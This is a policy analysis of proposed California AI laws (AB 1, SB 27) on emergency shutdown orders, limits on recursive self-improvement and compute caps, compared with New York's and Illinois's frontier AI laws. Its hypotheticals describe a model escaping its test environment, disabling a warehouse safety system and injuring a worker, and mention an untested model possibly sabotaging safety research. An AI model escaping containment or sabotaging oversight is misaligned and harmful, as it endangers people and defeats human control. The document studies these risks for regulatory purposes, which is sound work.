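California's general rules for emergency decisions by state agencies give a reasonable idea of what to expect if a new law didn't set its own. Under the state's Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that has adopted the necessary regulations can act at once against an immediate danger to public health, safety or welfare, but it can grant only temporary relief. If practicable, it must first give the company notice and a chance to respond, which could be by telephone. After acting, the agency has ten days to begin a proper hearing, and the company can go to court without waiting for it.

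Federal mining law contains a closer parallel. Inspectors must order a surface mine to stop at once if it creates an immediate danger to the public. The operator can ask for temporary relief and must get an answer within five days. The order expires after 30 days unless the government has held a hearing. Mine owners argued that stopping work before a hearing violated their right to due process. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), because an emergency can justify acting first if a prompt hearing follows.

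AI may justify shorter shutdown orders than mining. A company that lost its main product for thirty days could lose many of its customers to a rival. But investigators may need more than a weekend to find out why a model escaped. One solution would be to let the state act immediately but have its order expire after about three days unless a judge reviewed the evidence and extended it.

### Objections to acting before a court does

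Instead of letting an emergency agency order a shutdown on its own, the state could ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can grant within a day and sometimes within hours. If the agency could act alone, a governor could use that power to punish a company that had criticized him, or an anxious official could shut down a widely used service because of a false report. Even if a judge reversed the order a few days later, the company would have lost business and perhaps its reputation.

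There are two good reasons for letting the state act before going to a judge. A program can do a great deal of damage in the hours that lawyers need to prepare an application. The Office of Emergency Services would also already have the incident reports and could hear directly from evaluators inside the company, while a judge on weekend duty would start with none of this information. These reasons don't justify letting the state keep an order in force for weeks. Requiring written findings, a short time limit and early review by a judge would deal with most of the danger of misuse.

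Such details take time to draft. But according to Saxena, Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had already drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. AB 1 will probably go through the ordinary committee process instead, which is slower but a better way to write a power of this kind.

Shutdown powers could also discourage reporting. Today an incident report has few consequences for the company that files it. If a report could lead to an order stopping the company's main product, its lawyers would have a reason to interpret the definition of an incident narrowly and to delay reporting until they were certain. Moses argues that companies' own risk reports already underestimate threats and leave out important information. The risk of underreporting is smaller if the state has other sources of information, which is a reason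 to pass AB 1's provisions on evaluators and whistleblower protections together with the emergency power. The report's test for a shutdown order also helps, because a developer that reports early and contains the problem itself would not meet it.

### Disruption to users

Stopping a popular model would harm many people who had nothing to do with the incident, including patients whose hospitals use it. An abrupt stop can also be dangerous if an agent is halfway through changing a power grid's settings. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider, as appropriate, the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. AB 1 should require the officials who issue shutdown orders to consider the same risk.

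A shutdown order could stop only one version of a model, remove its internet access, or pause its use as an autonomous agent while leaving the ordinary chatbot running. The response could then match the danger. If a developer fails to stop an agent from hacking, that is a reason to take away the agent's tools, but a model that reliably helps people make a biological weapon may have to go offline completely.

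A rough calculation shows why the evidence should be stronger for a product in wide use. Leaving aside harm to people, an order is worth its cost when:

p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the harm will happen without the order, H is the size of the harm, and C is the cost of the shutdown. The formula assumes that the order would prevent the harm. Suppose the harm is $1 billion, SB 53's figure for property. If stopping a widely used model cost the developer and its customers $50 million a day, a three-day order would cost $150 million, and p would have to be above 15% to justify it. Pausing the training run with 50,000 chips for the same three days would cost about $7 million, so p would have to be above only about 0.7%. Both thresholds would fall sharply if lives were at risk. The state should therefore be much more willing to halt training or internal tests than to switch off a product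 that hospitals use.

### Claims under the First Amendment

A developer could argue that a shutdown order violates its freedom of speech or its users' right to receive information. Federal appeals courts have treated computer source code as protected speech since about 2000. Chatbots also produce language, and of all restrictions on speech, American courts are least willing to accept official orders that stop it in advance, known as prior restraints.

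The state has several answers. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that code is speech but allowed restrictions aimed at what the code does when it runs. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code because they are billions of numbers that no one can read. Judges also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the companion chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat chatbot output as speech.

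The state could also point out that the First Amendment doesn't protect a business from closure for reasons unrelated to speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials had sought to close a bookstore because of prostitution there, and the Supreme Court held that the closure raised no First Amendment issue. The Court was more cautious in the TikTok case of January 2025, where it assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law that threatened to shut down an app with 170 million American users. It upheld the law because the law's main purpose, keeping users' data from China, was unrelated to the content of their speech.

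The outcome in court would therefore depend heavily on the reason for the order. If a model had broken into another company's servers, the state would be regulating conduct and would probably win. A court would scrutinize an order more closely if the model had given users instructions for making a pathogen, because the danger would come from the content of its answers. The state would have the most trouble defending an order that stopped a model over false or offensive political statements, but such statements would not be a critical safety incident under SB 53 or, as far as Bauer-Kahan's summary shows, under AB 1. So a narrow definition of the emergency would legally protect both the state and developers.

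### Who supports the power and who doesn't

According to Moses, AI companies tend to oppose letting the government shut down their models, though he expected some version of the power to pass anyway. Their employees are more divided. Mowshowitz lists Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI among those who welcomed the December bills, and says Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the bills urgent and hoped Google would support them. All three were giving personal opinions of the bills as a whole, not of emergency orders in particular.

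*EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026) welcomed the September order as the start of a needed discussion. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, considers biased automated decisions about matters such as employment a more immediate concern than rogue superintelligence. A shutdown power would do little for someone rejected for a job by a biased program. That is a good reason to pass other laws as well, but the attacks on outside companies in 2026 were also real, and California had no power to order anyone to stop them.

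## Limits on AI that builds its own successors

A shutdown order can stop an existing model. The November report also recommends limits on how companies build new ones, because AI does a growing share of the research behind them. The Governor of California's release defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a model designing the next one "without human input". The fear is that each model will build a better one in a self-sustaining loop that people can no longer follow or control.

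### How this differs from ordinary automation

AI companies use AI throughout their research. An engineer may ask a model to write a test program, or leave an agent to try fifty versions of a training setting overnight. Neither use is RSI under the Governor's definition, because a person chooses the task and decides what to do with the results.

An AI system can speed up its own training without meeting the definition. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses Google's Gemini models to write and test computer programs. It found a faster way to do a calculation central to training Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. But people picked the problem, decided how to score the answers and chose to use the result.

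A company can always stay outside the literal definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) by keeping some human input. Suppose agents propose the experiments, run them, interpret the results and write the code for the next training run, while a manager approves the plan each week after reading a one-page summary. Under that definition, this isn't RSI. A better test would be whether the manager understands the work well enough to reject it, although that is much harder to check than whether the manager signed off. Jackson addresses the same problem in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

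The last human tasks matter because they hold back everything else. If AI does a fraction f of the research s times as fast as people would, and people do the rest at their usual speed, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI works 100 times as fast as people and does half the research, the research as a whole goes about twice as fast. If AI does 90%, it goes about 9 times as fast, and at 99%, about 50 times. A company's research could therefore speed up moderately as the company automates most of the work, then very abruptly as it automates the rest.

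The formula leaves out the time that experiments take to run. An agent might think of a hundred ideas in an hour, but it can test only as many as the company's chips allow. This is the main reason to think that limiting computing power could slow self-improvement.

### Disclosure and a possible cap

The November report proposes requiring companies to disclose how far they have automated their AI research. It separately proposes giving the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

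The disclosure proposal appears to cover more than the proposed cap. The Governor's release describes transparency into both "automated AI R&D and RSI", but a power to cap only "the most dangerous modes". A company whose agents write most of its code while its researchers choose every experiment would probably have to disclose this but not face a cap. That seems sensible, since the state would need to see the trend toward automation well before AI could develop its successors without human researchers.

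SB 53 doesn't require developers to measure, disclose or cap the automation of their AI research. A large developer might mention automated research in its confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

The release doesn't specify what companies would have to measure. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count but not very informative, because a model can write 95% of the lines while people make every important decision. How much AI speeds up research is closer to the real concern, but people estimate it badly. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% is out of date, but the experiment is a good reason not to rely on employees'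 impressions.

Records of which decisions are made by people and which by AI agents would be more useful. A company's logs can show how long agents work between human decisions, how many experiments a person approved individually, and whether an agent can start a large training run by itself. Outside evaluators could check a sample of these records and ask the people who approved the work to explain their decisions.

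The release gives the cap's purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophic harm, but does not specify its level, unit or trigger. It describes a cap the state would have the power to impose, so companies would not necessarily face a limit from the first day.

### Self-improvement as a catastrophic risk under AB 1

SB 53's current definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident with mass casualties or enormous losses. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) fits that definition poorly, because designing a better model hurts nobody in itself, and the danger comes later from what the new model can do.

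According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 would treat recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a catastrophic risk, and the bill has its own definition of the term. The effect depends on how the bill classifies RSI. If RSI is a catastrophic risk in its own right, developers would have to assess it even if they can't identify a likely disaster. If it is only added to the list of dangerous behaviors, a developer could still argue that no foreseeable incident would cause 50 casualties. Mowshowitz's summary suggests that the bill treats RSI as a risk in its own right.

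In that version, many existing duties would extend to RSI automatically. A large developer would have to explain in its framework at what point it considers a model capable of RSI and what it will do then. The risk assessment that AB 1 requires before internal use would also have to cover RSI, which matters because companies do this research with models they haven't released. SB 53's whistleblower rules could protect a safety researcher who warned the Attorney General that agents had taken over the design of the next model. But AB 1 doesn't seem to set a standing limit on the research itself.

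### What SB 27 would limit

SB 27 would set limits. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* refers to them as "speed limits". Besides the monthly reports on computing power, Mowshowitz lists three main provisions:

- a cap on the share of computing power that a developer may use for AI research and development;
- a minimum that it must spend on safety and security;
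- a delay before it may use a new model for AI research.

Sources describe the cap differently. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a limit on computing power for recursive self-improvement, while Data Governance Signal describes a limit on computing power for building more capable systems. The limit Data Governance Signal describes would cover a company's ordinary training runs, but the one in Focal News might not.

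It is also unclear whether the limits would apply from the start. Focal News reports that companies would face a cap and a waiting period, both of which the Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust every quarter. But Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes a power for the office to intervene if AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' ability to control it. The formal findings that Data Governance Signal describes also suggest that the limits would not apply automatically.

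These accounts are compatible if the bill sets starting limits and requires findings before the office changes them or adds others. Mowshowitz's summary supports this reading. He says the bill would impose the cap, the minimum and the delay, and could impose stricter speed limits or even absolute limits on capability.

If the trigger is the pace of progress, the office would need records of automation like those described above, or regular tests of each company's newest models. Monthly reports would show a company moving chips from serving customers to research, but not whether the research was producing results any faster.

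Focal News describes a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, apparently SB 11, that would go further and temporarily ban the development of self-improving AI.

The texts compare as follows:

| Text | Disclosure | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | None |
| November report (recommendation) | How far companies automate AI research | State power to cap RSI |
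| AB 1 (bill) | RSI as part of risk assessments | No standing limit, though the state could issue emergency orders |
| SB 27 (bill) | Monthly public reports on the use of computing power | Cap on research, minimum for safety, delay before using new models for research |

### A hypothetical company with a 15% cap

The company, its figures and the 15% cap in this example are all hypothetical. The company has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The cap therefore allows 10.8 million chip-hours for AI research. The company uses its chips like this:

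| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 36.0 | 50% |
| Training the next model | 18.0 | 25% |
| Experiments that researchers design | 7.2 | 10% |
| Experiments that AI agents design and run | 5.4 | 7.5% |
| Safety research | 3.6 | 5% |
| AI assistants that write code for researchers | 1.8 | 2.5% |

If the cap covers only the experiments that agents design, the company is at 7.5%, half the 15% limit. Including coding assistants raises the total to 10%. Adding the researchers' own experiments raises it to 20%, and the company has to cut 3.6 million chip-hours. If the cap also covers training the next model, the total is 45%, and the company must give up two thirds of the counted work.

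A precise definition would settle that question, but some work would still be hard to classify. Experiments that teach a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, make it both safer and a better product. A company at 20% could drop to 15% just by relabeling 3.6 million chip-hours of these experiments as safety research. The same relabeling would help it meet the minimum for safety.

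Computing power used to serve customers is another gray area. In the company's records, a researcher who uses its public chatbot to write code may look like any other user. If the company pays for access to a competitor's model, the competitor would presumably count that computing power as serving customers, and neither company would count it as research.

The work closest to RSI may use the least computing power. An agent that writes the plan for the next model might need only a few thousand chip-hours, far less than 1% of the company's total, while the training run that follows the plan needs 18 million. A report that divided computing power into three categories would look the same whether a person or an agent had written the plan.

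Evaluators could catch crude attempts to mislabel computing jobs. Large companies use scheduling software that records who started each job and how many chips it used, so an evaluator could pick a few hundred jobs at random and compare each job's code with its label. Deciding whether an experiment counts as safety research would take more judgment, and evaluators would need written rules to reach consistent answers.

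### Objections to a cap set as a share

Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a well-known pseudonymous commentator who has worked at OpenAI, has mixed feelings about SB 27. Roon worries, with good reason, about the bill's "fractional compute caps" but supports other parts of it.

A research limit set as a percentage of a company's computing power rises as the company grows. If the hypothetical company bought another 100,000 chips to serve customers, its research allowance would double to 21.6 million chip-hours a month. A company could therefore increase its allowance by selling more chatbot subscriptions, a reason unrelated to safety.

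The same rule would be very harsh on a laboratory with no customers, because nearly all its computing power goes to research. Under a 15% cap, it would have to leave most of its chips idle or find another use for them. It would be odd if releasing a product were the only way to avoid this problem. AB 1's spending test would make such a laboratory a large developer, and SB 27 might well use the same test.

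Better algorithms also weaken a cap over time. If researchers find a way to run the same experiment with half the computing power, a 15% cap allows twice as many experiments. The state could lower the cap at a quarterly review, but it would first have to learn about the improvement, which the company would probably regard as a trade secret.

A fixed limit, such as a maximum number of operations per month, would avoid the first two problems. But someone would have to decide how much research is safe in absolute terms, and nobody has a convincing way to do that. A percentage at least makes companies keep some balance between research and safety as they grow. It may be best to use the monthly figures to alert the state to sudden changes, and to rely more on the delay on new models to slow companies down.

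### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has adopted its own delay, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called an experiment. He announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026 that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful.

The wait gives staff time to test a model before it starts helping to design the next one. It slows research by less than 14 days, because the older models keep working in the meantime. If research goes s times as fast with the new model, the work done in a wait of w days would otherwise have taken w/s days. The time lost is:

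w − w/s

A 14-day wait sets the company's research back about three days if the new model makes research 30% faster, and about nine days if it makes research three times as fast. So the wait delays research most when a new model is a big improvement, which is also when people most need time to examine it.

In the same announcement, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. A short delay at one company gives it time for tests but probably doesn't slow the field much, because its competitors can keep training.

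SB 27's delay would differ from Anthropic's mainly in who controls it. Anthropic chose the length of its wait, decides which models count as new, and can end the experiment when it likes. Under SB 27, the Office of Emergency Services could lengthen or shorten the delay, and Anthropic's largest competitors would have to wait too. SB 53's ban on materially false statements already gives Anthropic's promise a little legal force, and adding the promise to Anthropic's safety framework would give it more.

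A legal delay would need a clear starting point. A nearly finished copy of a model, saved during training, may be almost as useful for research as the final one. If the delay started only when training ended, a company could use the earlier copy for research before then. The delay should start when the company first has a copy above some level of ability, or the law should forbid research use of any copy until the delay is over.

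The Legislature would also have to decide whether safety research could start immediately, as Anthropic's rule seems to allow. An immediate start would give safety researchers the best tools sooner, but a model that nobody has tested properly might do the research badly or even sabotage it.

### The case for a common limit

Supporters of SB 27 argue that companies won't slow down enough on their own. According to White, Becker said at the bill's launch that "the race dynamic is fueling nonstop acceleration" and that AI companies had told him how frightened they were of the current trajectory. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, said companies were neglecting basic safety practices because they would not risk falling behind.

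This is a strong argument for a law instead of voluntary promises. A company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors, but if all of them have to wait, none gains from rushing. But this holds only among the companies the law covers. Becker told reporters that the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, but did not name them. A Chinese developer with no business in California could ignore the law and would catch up by as much time as the others lost.

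The bill would also give the Office of Emergency Services a difficult job. The office would have to decide every quarter how much research a few companies may do, which is more like setting interest rates than responding to an earthquake. Moses points out that there is no consensus on what "pacing the frontier" would mean in practice. The state would need economists and machine learning researchers as well as evaluators. Becker said the cost of independent evaluation had not yet been determined.

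Mowshowitz writes that a year ago he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27, because he feared the state would apply it poorly or too aggressively. He supports it now because he thinks RSI could be less than a year away. If it is, an ordinary bill that took effect in January 2028 might come too late. If RSI is several years away, the Legislature has time to test the monthly reports before relying on them to set a cap.

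## How the proposals compare with New York's and Illinois's laws

New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law modeled largely on California's SB 53. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, so until then SB 53 is the only one of the three in force. Neither state has anything like the embedded evaluators, shutdown orders or research limits now proposed in California. Illinois comes closest, because from 2028 it will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

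### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and rewrote it before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewrite brought the Act much closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the rewrite replaced a test based on computing power with California's revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

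The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same thresholds as SB 53 (10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue) and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Unlike SB 53, it applies only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. Few universities could afford a training run that costs around $140 million at the prices used earlier.

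New York requires large developers to publish a safety framework on the same ten subjects as California. The wording differs slightly, although Morrison Foerster calls the two states' frameworks identical. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. A court might give this difference little weight, but a framework that gave each subject one vague sentence would be harder to defend in New York.

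Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office can adopt rules, and the Act lets it consider requiring more reports or publications, such as follow-up information after an incident. New York could therefore add some reporting duties by regulation, but California would need a new statute for most of what the November report recommends.

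A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the office every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement names three contacts and, for a privately held company, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and so will its counterpart in Illinois. Outsiders now have to estimate which companies are large frontier developers in California, but these lists should show them because both states use SB 53's thresholds.

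Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. A safety researcher in New York would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

### Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the annual audit distinguishes this law from the other two.

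Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains" a frontier model or initiates its training, while California and New York say "has trained". A company that trained one frontier model and then stopped training them might therefore remain covered in California and New York but not in Illinois.

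The Illinois Act takes effect in two stages. The rules on transparency reports, incident reports, disclosure statements and whistleblower protections begin on 1 January 2027. The framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The later date makes little difference for the framework, since SB 53 already requires large developers to publish one.

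Under Illinois's Act, incident reports are due within 72 hours to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency (the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security). Large developers must file a disclosure statement every year and publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Act also prevents Illinois cities from regulating frontier models.

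### The laws and proposals side by side

The last column combines the November report with the December bills, and each entry identifies its source. Nothing in that column is law.

| | SB 53 (in force) | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027) | California proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Same, if partly in New York | Above 10^26 operations | AB 1: above 10^25 |
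| Large developers | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | AB 1: over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Published documents | Framework, transparency reports | Same | Same, plus audit summary and redacted audit report | SB 27: monthly computing reports as well |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | AB 1: 24 hours |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | AB 1: one hour |
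| Outside checks | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 | Report: at every stage. AB 1: embedded evaluators |
| Main office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, with the Attorney General | AB 1: Office of Emergency Services |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | None | None | Report and AB 1: emergency orders |
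| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | SB 53's, unless a bill changes it |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later | Ordinarily 1 January 2028 for a bill passed in 2027 |

New York and Illinois both require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but the penalties in both Acts apply only to large developers.

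Neither New York's nor Illinois's law mentions recursive self-improvement. California's November report does, but its supporters describe that part differently. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said the report includes a ban on self-improvement, according to Newsroom America, while the governor's release describes a power to cap it.

### Who sets the safety standard

In all three states, developers write their own safety frameworks, because New York and Illinois kept the system California created in SB 53. California sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release, as Moses observes, and neither do New York and Illinois.

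New York's rulemaking power probably doesn't change this. The office could require companies to send it their frameworks or to explain more after an incident, because the Act lists those as examples. But if the office prohibited the release of any model above a certain level of risk, a developer would have a good argument that the Legislature never authorized that rule.

The November report would therefore separate California from the other two states on the most basic question. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, compares the three laws and defends their present approach, arguing that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency, because detailed rules can't keep up with AI. That is a good reason to have started with disclosure but a weaker reason to stop there, particularly if California's first rules beyond disclosure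 are about procedures.

### Who checks what companies say

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency. A company that first becomes a large developer after that has 90 days before the requirement applies.

The auditor needs experience with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes.

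The signed report must describe any material departures from the Act's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The Illinois audit checks whether the company kept its promises, not whether its model is safe, and the auditor doesn't have to test the model. The company in the earlier example, which promised only to have senior staff consider safeguards, could get a clean report however weak those safeguards were.

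The state may also see less than the auditor does. The Act gives the emergency management agency and the Attorney General access to the report "with redactions". Another section exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests the drafters expected officials to receive some. But the Act doesn't clearly entitle them to demand unredacted copies.

AB 1's evaluators would be more independent than Illinois's auditors, because developers choose and pay their own auditors under Illinois's law. The evaluators would also find problems sooner. If a developer skipped a promised test in February, an Illinois auditor who arrived in November might discover this only after the public had been using the model for months.

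An Illinois audit is much cheaper and easier to staff, though, and it has a definite legal basis, whereas AB 1's evaluators are only proposed in a bill. California's current alternative, SB 813, relies on a mild incentive. According to Moses, if someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit under SB 813 is relevant to liability but doesn't settle it.

If AB 1 passes, a large developer would probably need both an Illinois auditor and a California evaluator. Illinois requires the developer to "retain" its auditor, and an evaluator assigned by California would not meet that requirement. The Illinois auditor could still save time by relying on the evaluator's findings, if California's confidentiality rules allowed the evaluator to share them.

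### Whether a state can stop a model

New York and Illinois both prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains contact and ownership details, not evidence of safety, and neither Act lets officials reject a complete statement because the model is dangerous.

The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. Over a full year, the daily penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

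Both Acts preserve remedies under other laws. New York's Attorney General can already ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly breaks the law, and might use that power against a developer that ignored the RAISE Act. That power wouldn't help in the emergency the November report addresses, in which a developer can't control its model even though it may have followed every rule.

If California's Office of Emergency Services ordered a San Francisco company to shut down a model everywhere, hospitals in Chicago and banks in New York that use the model would lose it too. Illinois's and New York's laws give their officials no part in that decision.

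### One incident in three states

Suppose a large developer has its headquarters in San Francisco, engineers in New York and customers in Chicago. In March 2027 it is testing a new model that the New York engineers helped build.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, under which loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Suppose an engineer discovers that a model has escaped from its test environment and entered another company's network, but it has hidden nothing and nobody has been hurt. No report would be due in any of the three states.

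At 2 p.m. on Tuesday, the warehouse company calls to say that the model had switched off a safety system, and that a conveyor belt has broken a worker's arm. Other equipment there is still behaving strangely. The developer now has a critical safety incident and an imminent risk of serious injury. Its deadlines are:

| Deadline | What the developer must send | Required by |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 March, 2 p.m. | A warning to an appropriate authority, such as the police in Nevada | All three states |
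| Friday 5 March, 2 p.m. | An incident report to the office in New York's Department of Financial Services | New York |
| Friday 5 March, 2 p.m. | An incident report to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General | Illinois |
| Wednesday 17 March | An incident report to the Office of Emergency Services | California |

One warning should be enough for all three states, since each law requires the developer to tell whichever authority is appropriate for the incident. The developer still has to file the later reports, but can use nearly the same text four times because New York and Illinois require the same details as California. If the first version turns out to be wrong, the developer can amend it in every state.

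California, where the developer has its headquarters, would be entitled to the report 12 days after New York and Illinois. The company would probably report to all three states on Friday, because telling the other two about an injury while California waited would be legal but hard to explain.

New York's 72 hours run either from "a determination" that an incident has occurred or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The Act doesn't specify which applies if the two dates differ, so the deadline is uncertain. If the developer's lawyers took until the following Monday to decide whether the model had caused the injury, the company could argue that its New York report wasn't due until Thursday 11 March. The phrase may come from New York's cybersecurity rules for banks, which also count 72 hours from a determination. Illinois's law omits the phrase, so the Illinois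 report would be due on 5 March on any reading.

The RAISE Act arguably wouldn't apply to the model if only the San Francisco staff had built and tested it, using computers outside New York, even if the company sold its older models in the state. Illinois's reporting duty has no similar limit based on where the work is done.

AB 1 would probably make the escape itself reportable. Assuming that the 24 hours ran from discovery, the developer would have to tell the Office of Emergency Services by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, five hours before anyone at the company knew about the injury. The office could then ask where the model had gone, and perhaps order the developer to warn the warehouse. After the injury, the deadline for warning of imminent danger would be 3 p.m. on Tuesday instead of 2 p.m. on Wednesday.

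The Illinois audit covers the Act's section on frameworks, not its section on incident reports. But a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor in 2028 could check whether the company had followed its own procedure for an incident like this one.

### When a federal rule can replace a state's

Like California's SB 53, New York's and Illinois's laws let a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes much the same procedure in all three states, in which an office designates a federal rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and the developer declares that it will follow that rule.

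In California and New York, a federal rule can replace only the state duty to report incidents. In Illinois, it can also replace the duties on frameworks and audits, but the federal rule must require equivalent independent audits.

Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents to a federal agency within 48 hours and did not mention audits. California and New York could designate that law, because 48 hours is shorter than either state's deadline. Illinois could not designate it, even for incident reports. The San Francisco company would send one report to the federal agency and two more to Illinois officials.

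New York would still receive a copy, because a developer that uses its clause must send any federal report to the office and the federal authorities at the same time. Illinois's clause has no such requirement, and a federal rule can qualify in California without providing for reports to the state. If Illinois or California designated a federal rule, it might stop receiving incident reports unless the federal agency passed them on.

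If the federal deadline were seven days, California could accept it in place of its own 15-day deadline, but New York could hardly treat it as equivalent to its 72-hour deadline. Stricter reporting rules in California would make it less likely that a federal rule could replace them. AB 1's 24-hour deadline, for example, would rule out both the seven-day and the 48-hour federal versions.

### Whether complying with one state's law is enough

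A developer that reported an incident only to California would violate the law in New York and Illinois. The clauses on equivalent rules mention only federal rules, and both states specify that their duties apply in addition to any under other laws.

Most of the work of complying with one state's law carries over to the others. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit. A large developer could write one framework detailed enough for New York, put its risk summaries in the format Illinois requires, and report every incident within 72 hours. It would still need separate disclosure statements for New York and Illinois, plus an auditor for Illinois. Morrison Foerster advises developers preparing for Illinois to start with the documents they already have for the other states.

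Among lawyers, Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork of state AI laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have in effect created a national standard. For frontier developers, "national standard" fits better. The patchwork is more obvious across AI law as a whole. Rubio-Licht (2026) used the word in that broader sense in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, the day after the November report came out.

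AB 1 would make the three laws less alike. A developer that had used 3.6 × 10^25 operations would have duties in California but none under the other two laws. A developer with a larger model, $200 million in revenue and a large research budget would be a large frontier developer in California but an ordinary frontier developer in New York and Illinois. It would have state evaluators in its California office, but New York would not require it to publish a framework.

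George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard. That seems likely for deadlines and documents, since a company that has to tell California about an incident within 24 hours gains little by waiting three days to tell New York. It is less likely for the outside checks. A company could share its California evaluators' findings with New York officials, but no law would require it to.

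New York and Illinois could also amend their laws to match California's. Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring both states' laws, and Illinois added its audit requirement within ten months of Newsom signing SB 53. AB 1 has a reasonable chance of passing and giving them new provisions to copy, because Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the California Assembly, is a co-author, as Mowshowitz notes.

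## Penalties, dates and the conflict with federal law

Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53. A court sets the amount based on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. A company can incur a penalty by failing to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow its own safety framework, or by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

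These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. If the company with $200 million in revenue from the earlier example ignored its duty to report an incident, Attorney General Rob Bonta couldn't seek the $1 million penalty. He might still sue under California's general law against unfair business practices, which lets a court order a company to comply and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Whistleblowers can sue an employer of either size themselves, and a court can award them legal fees if they win.

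Bonta's office is monitoring compliance with SB 53, according to White. At the launch of SB 27, Bonta said that existing laws apply to AI companies and that his office was enforcing them.

### How much $1 million matters

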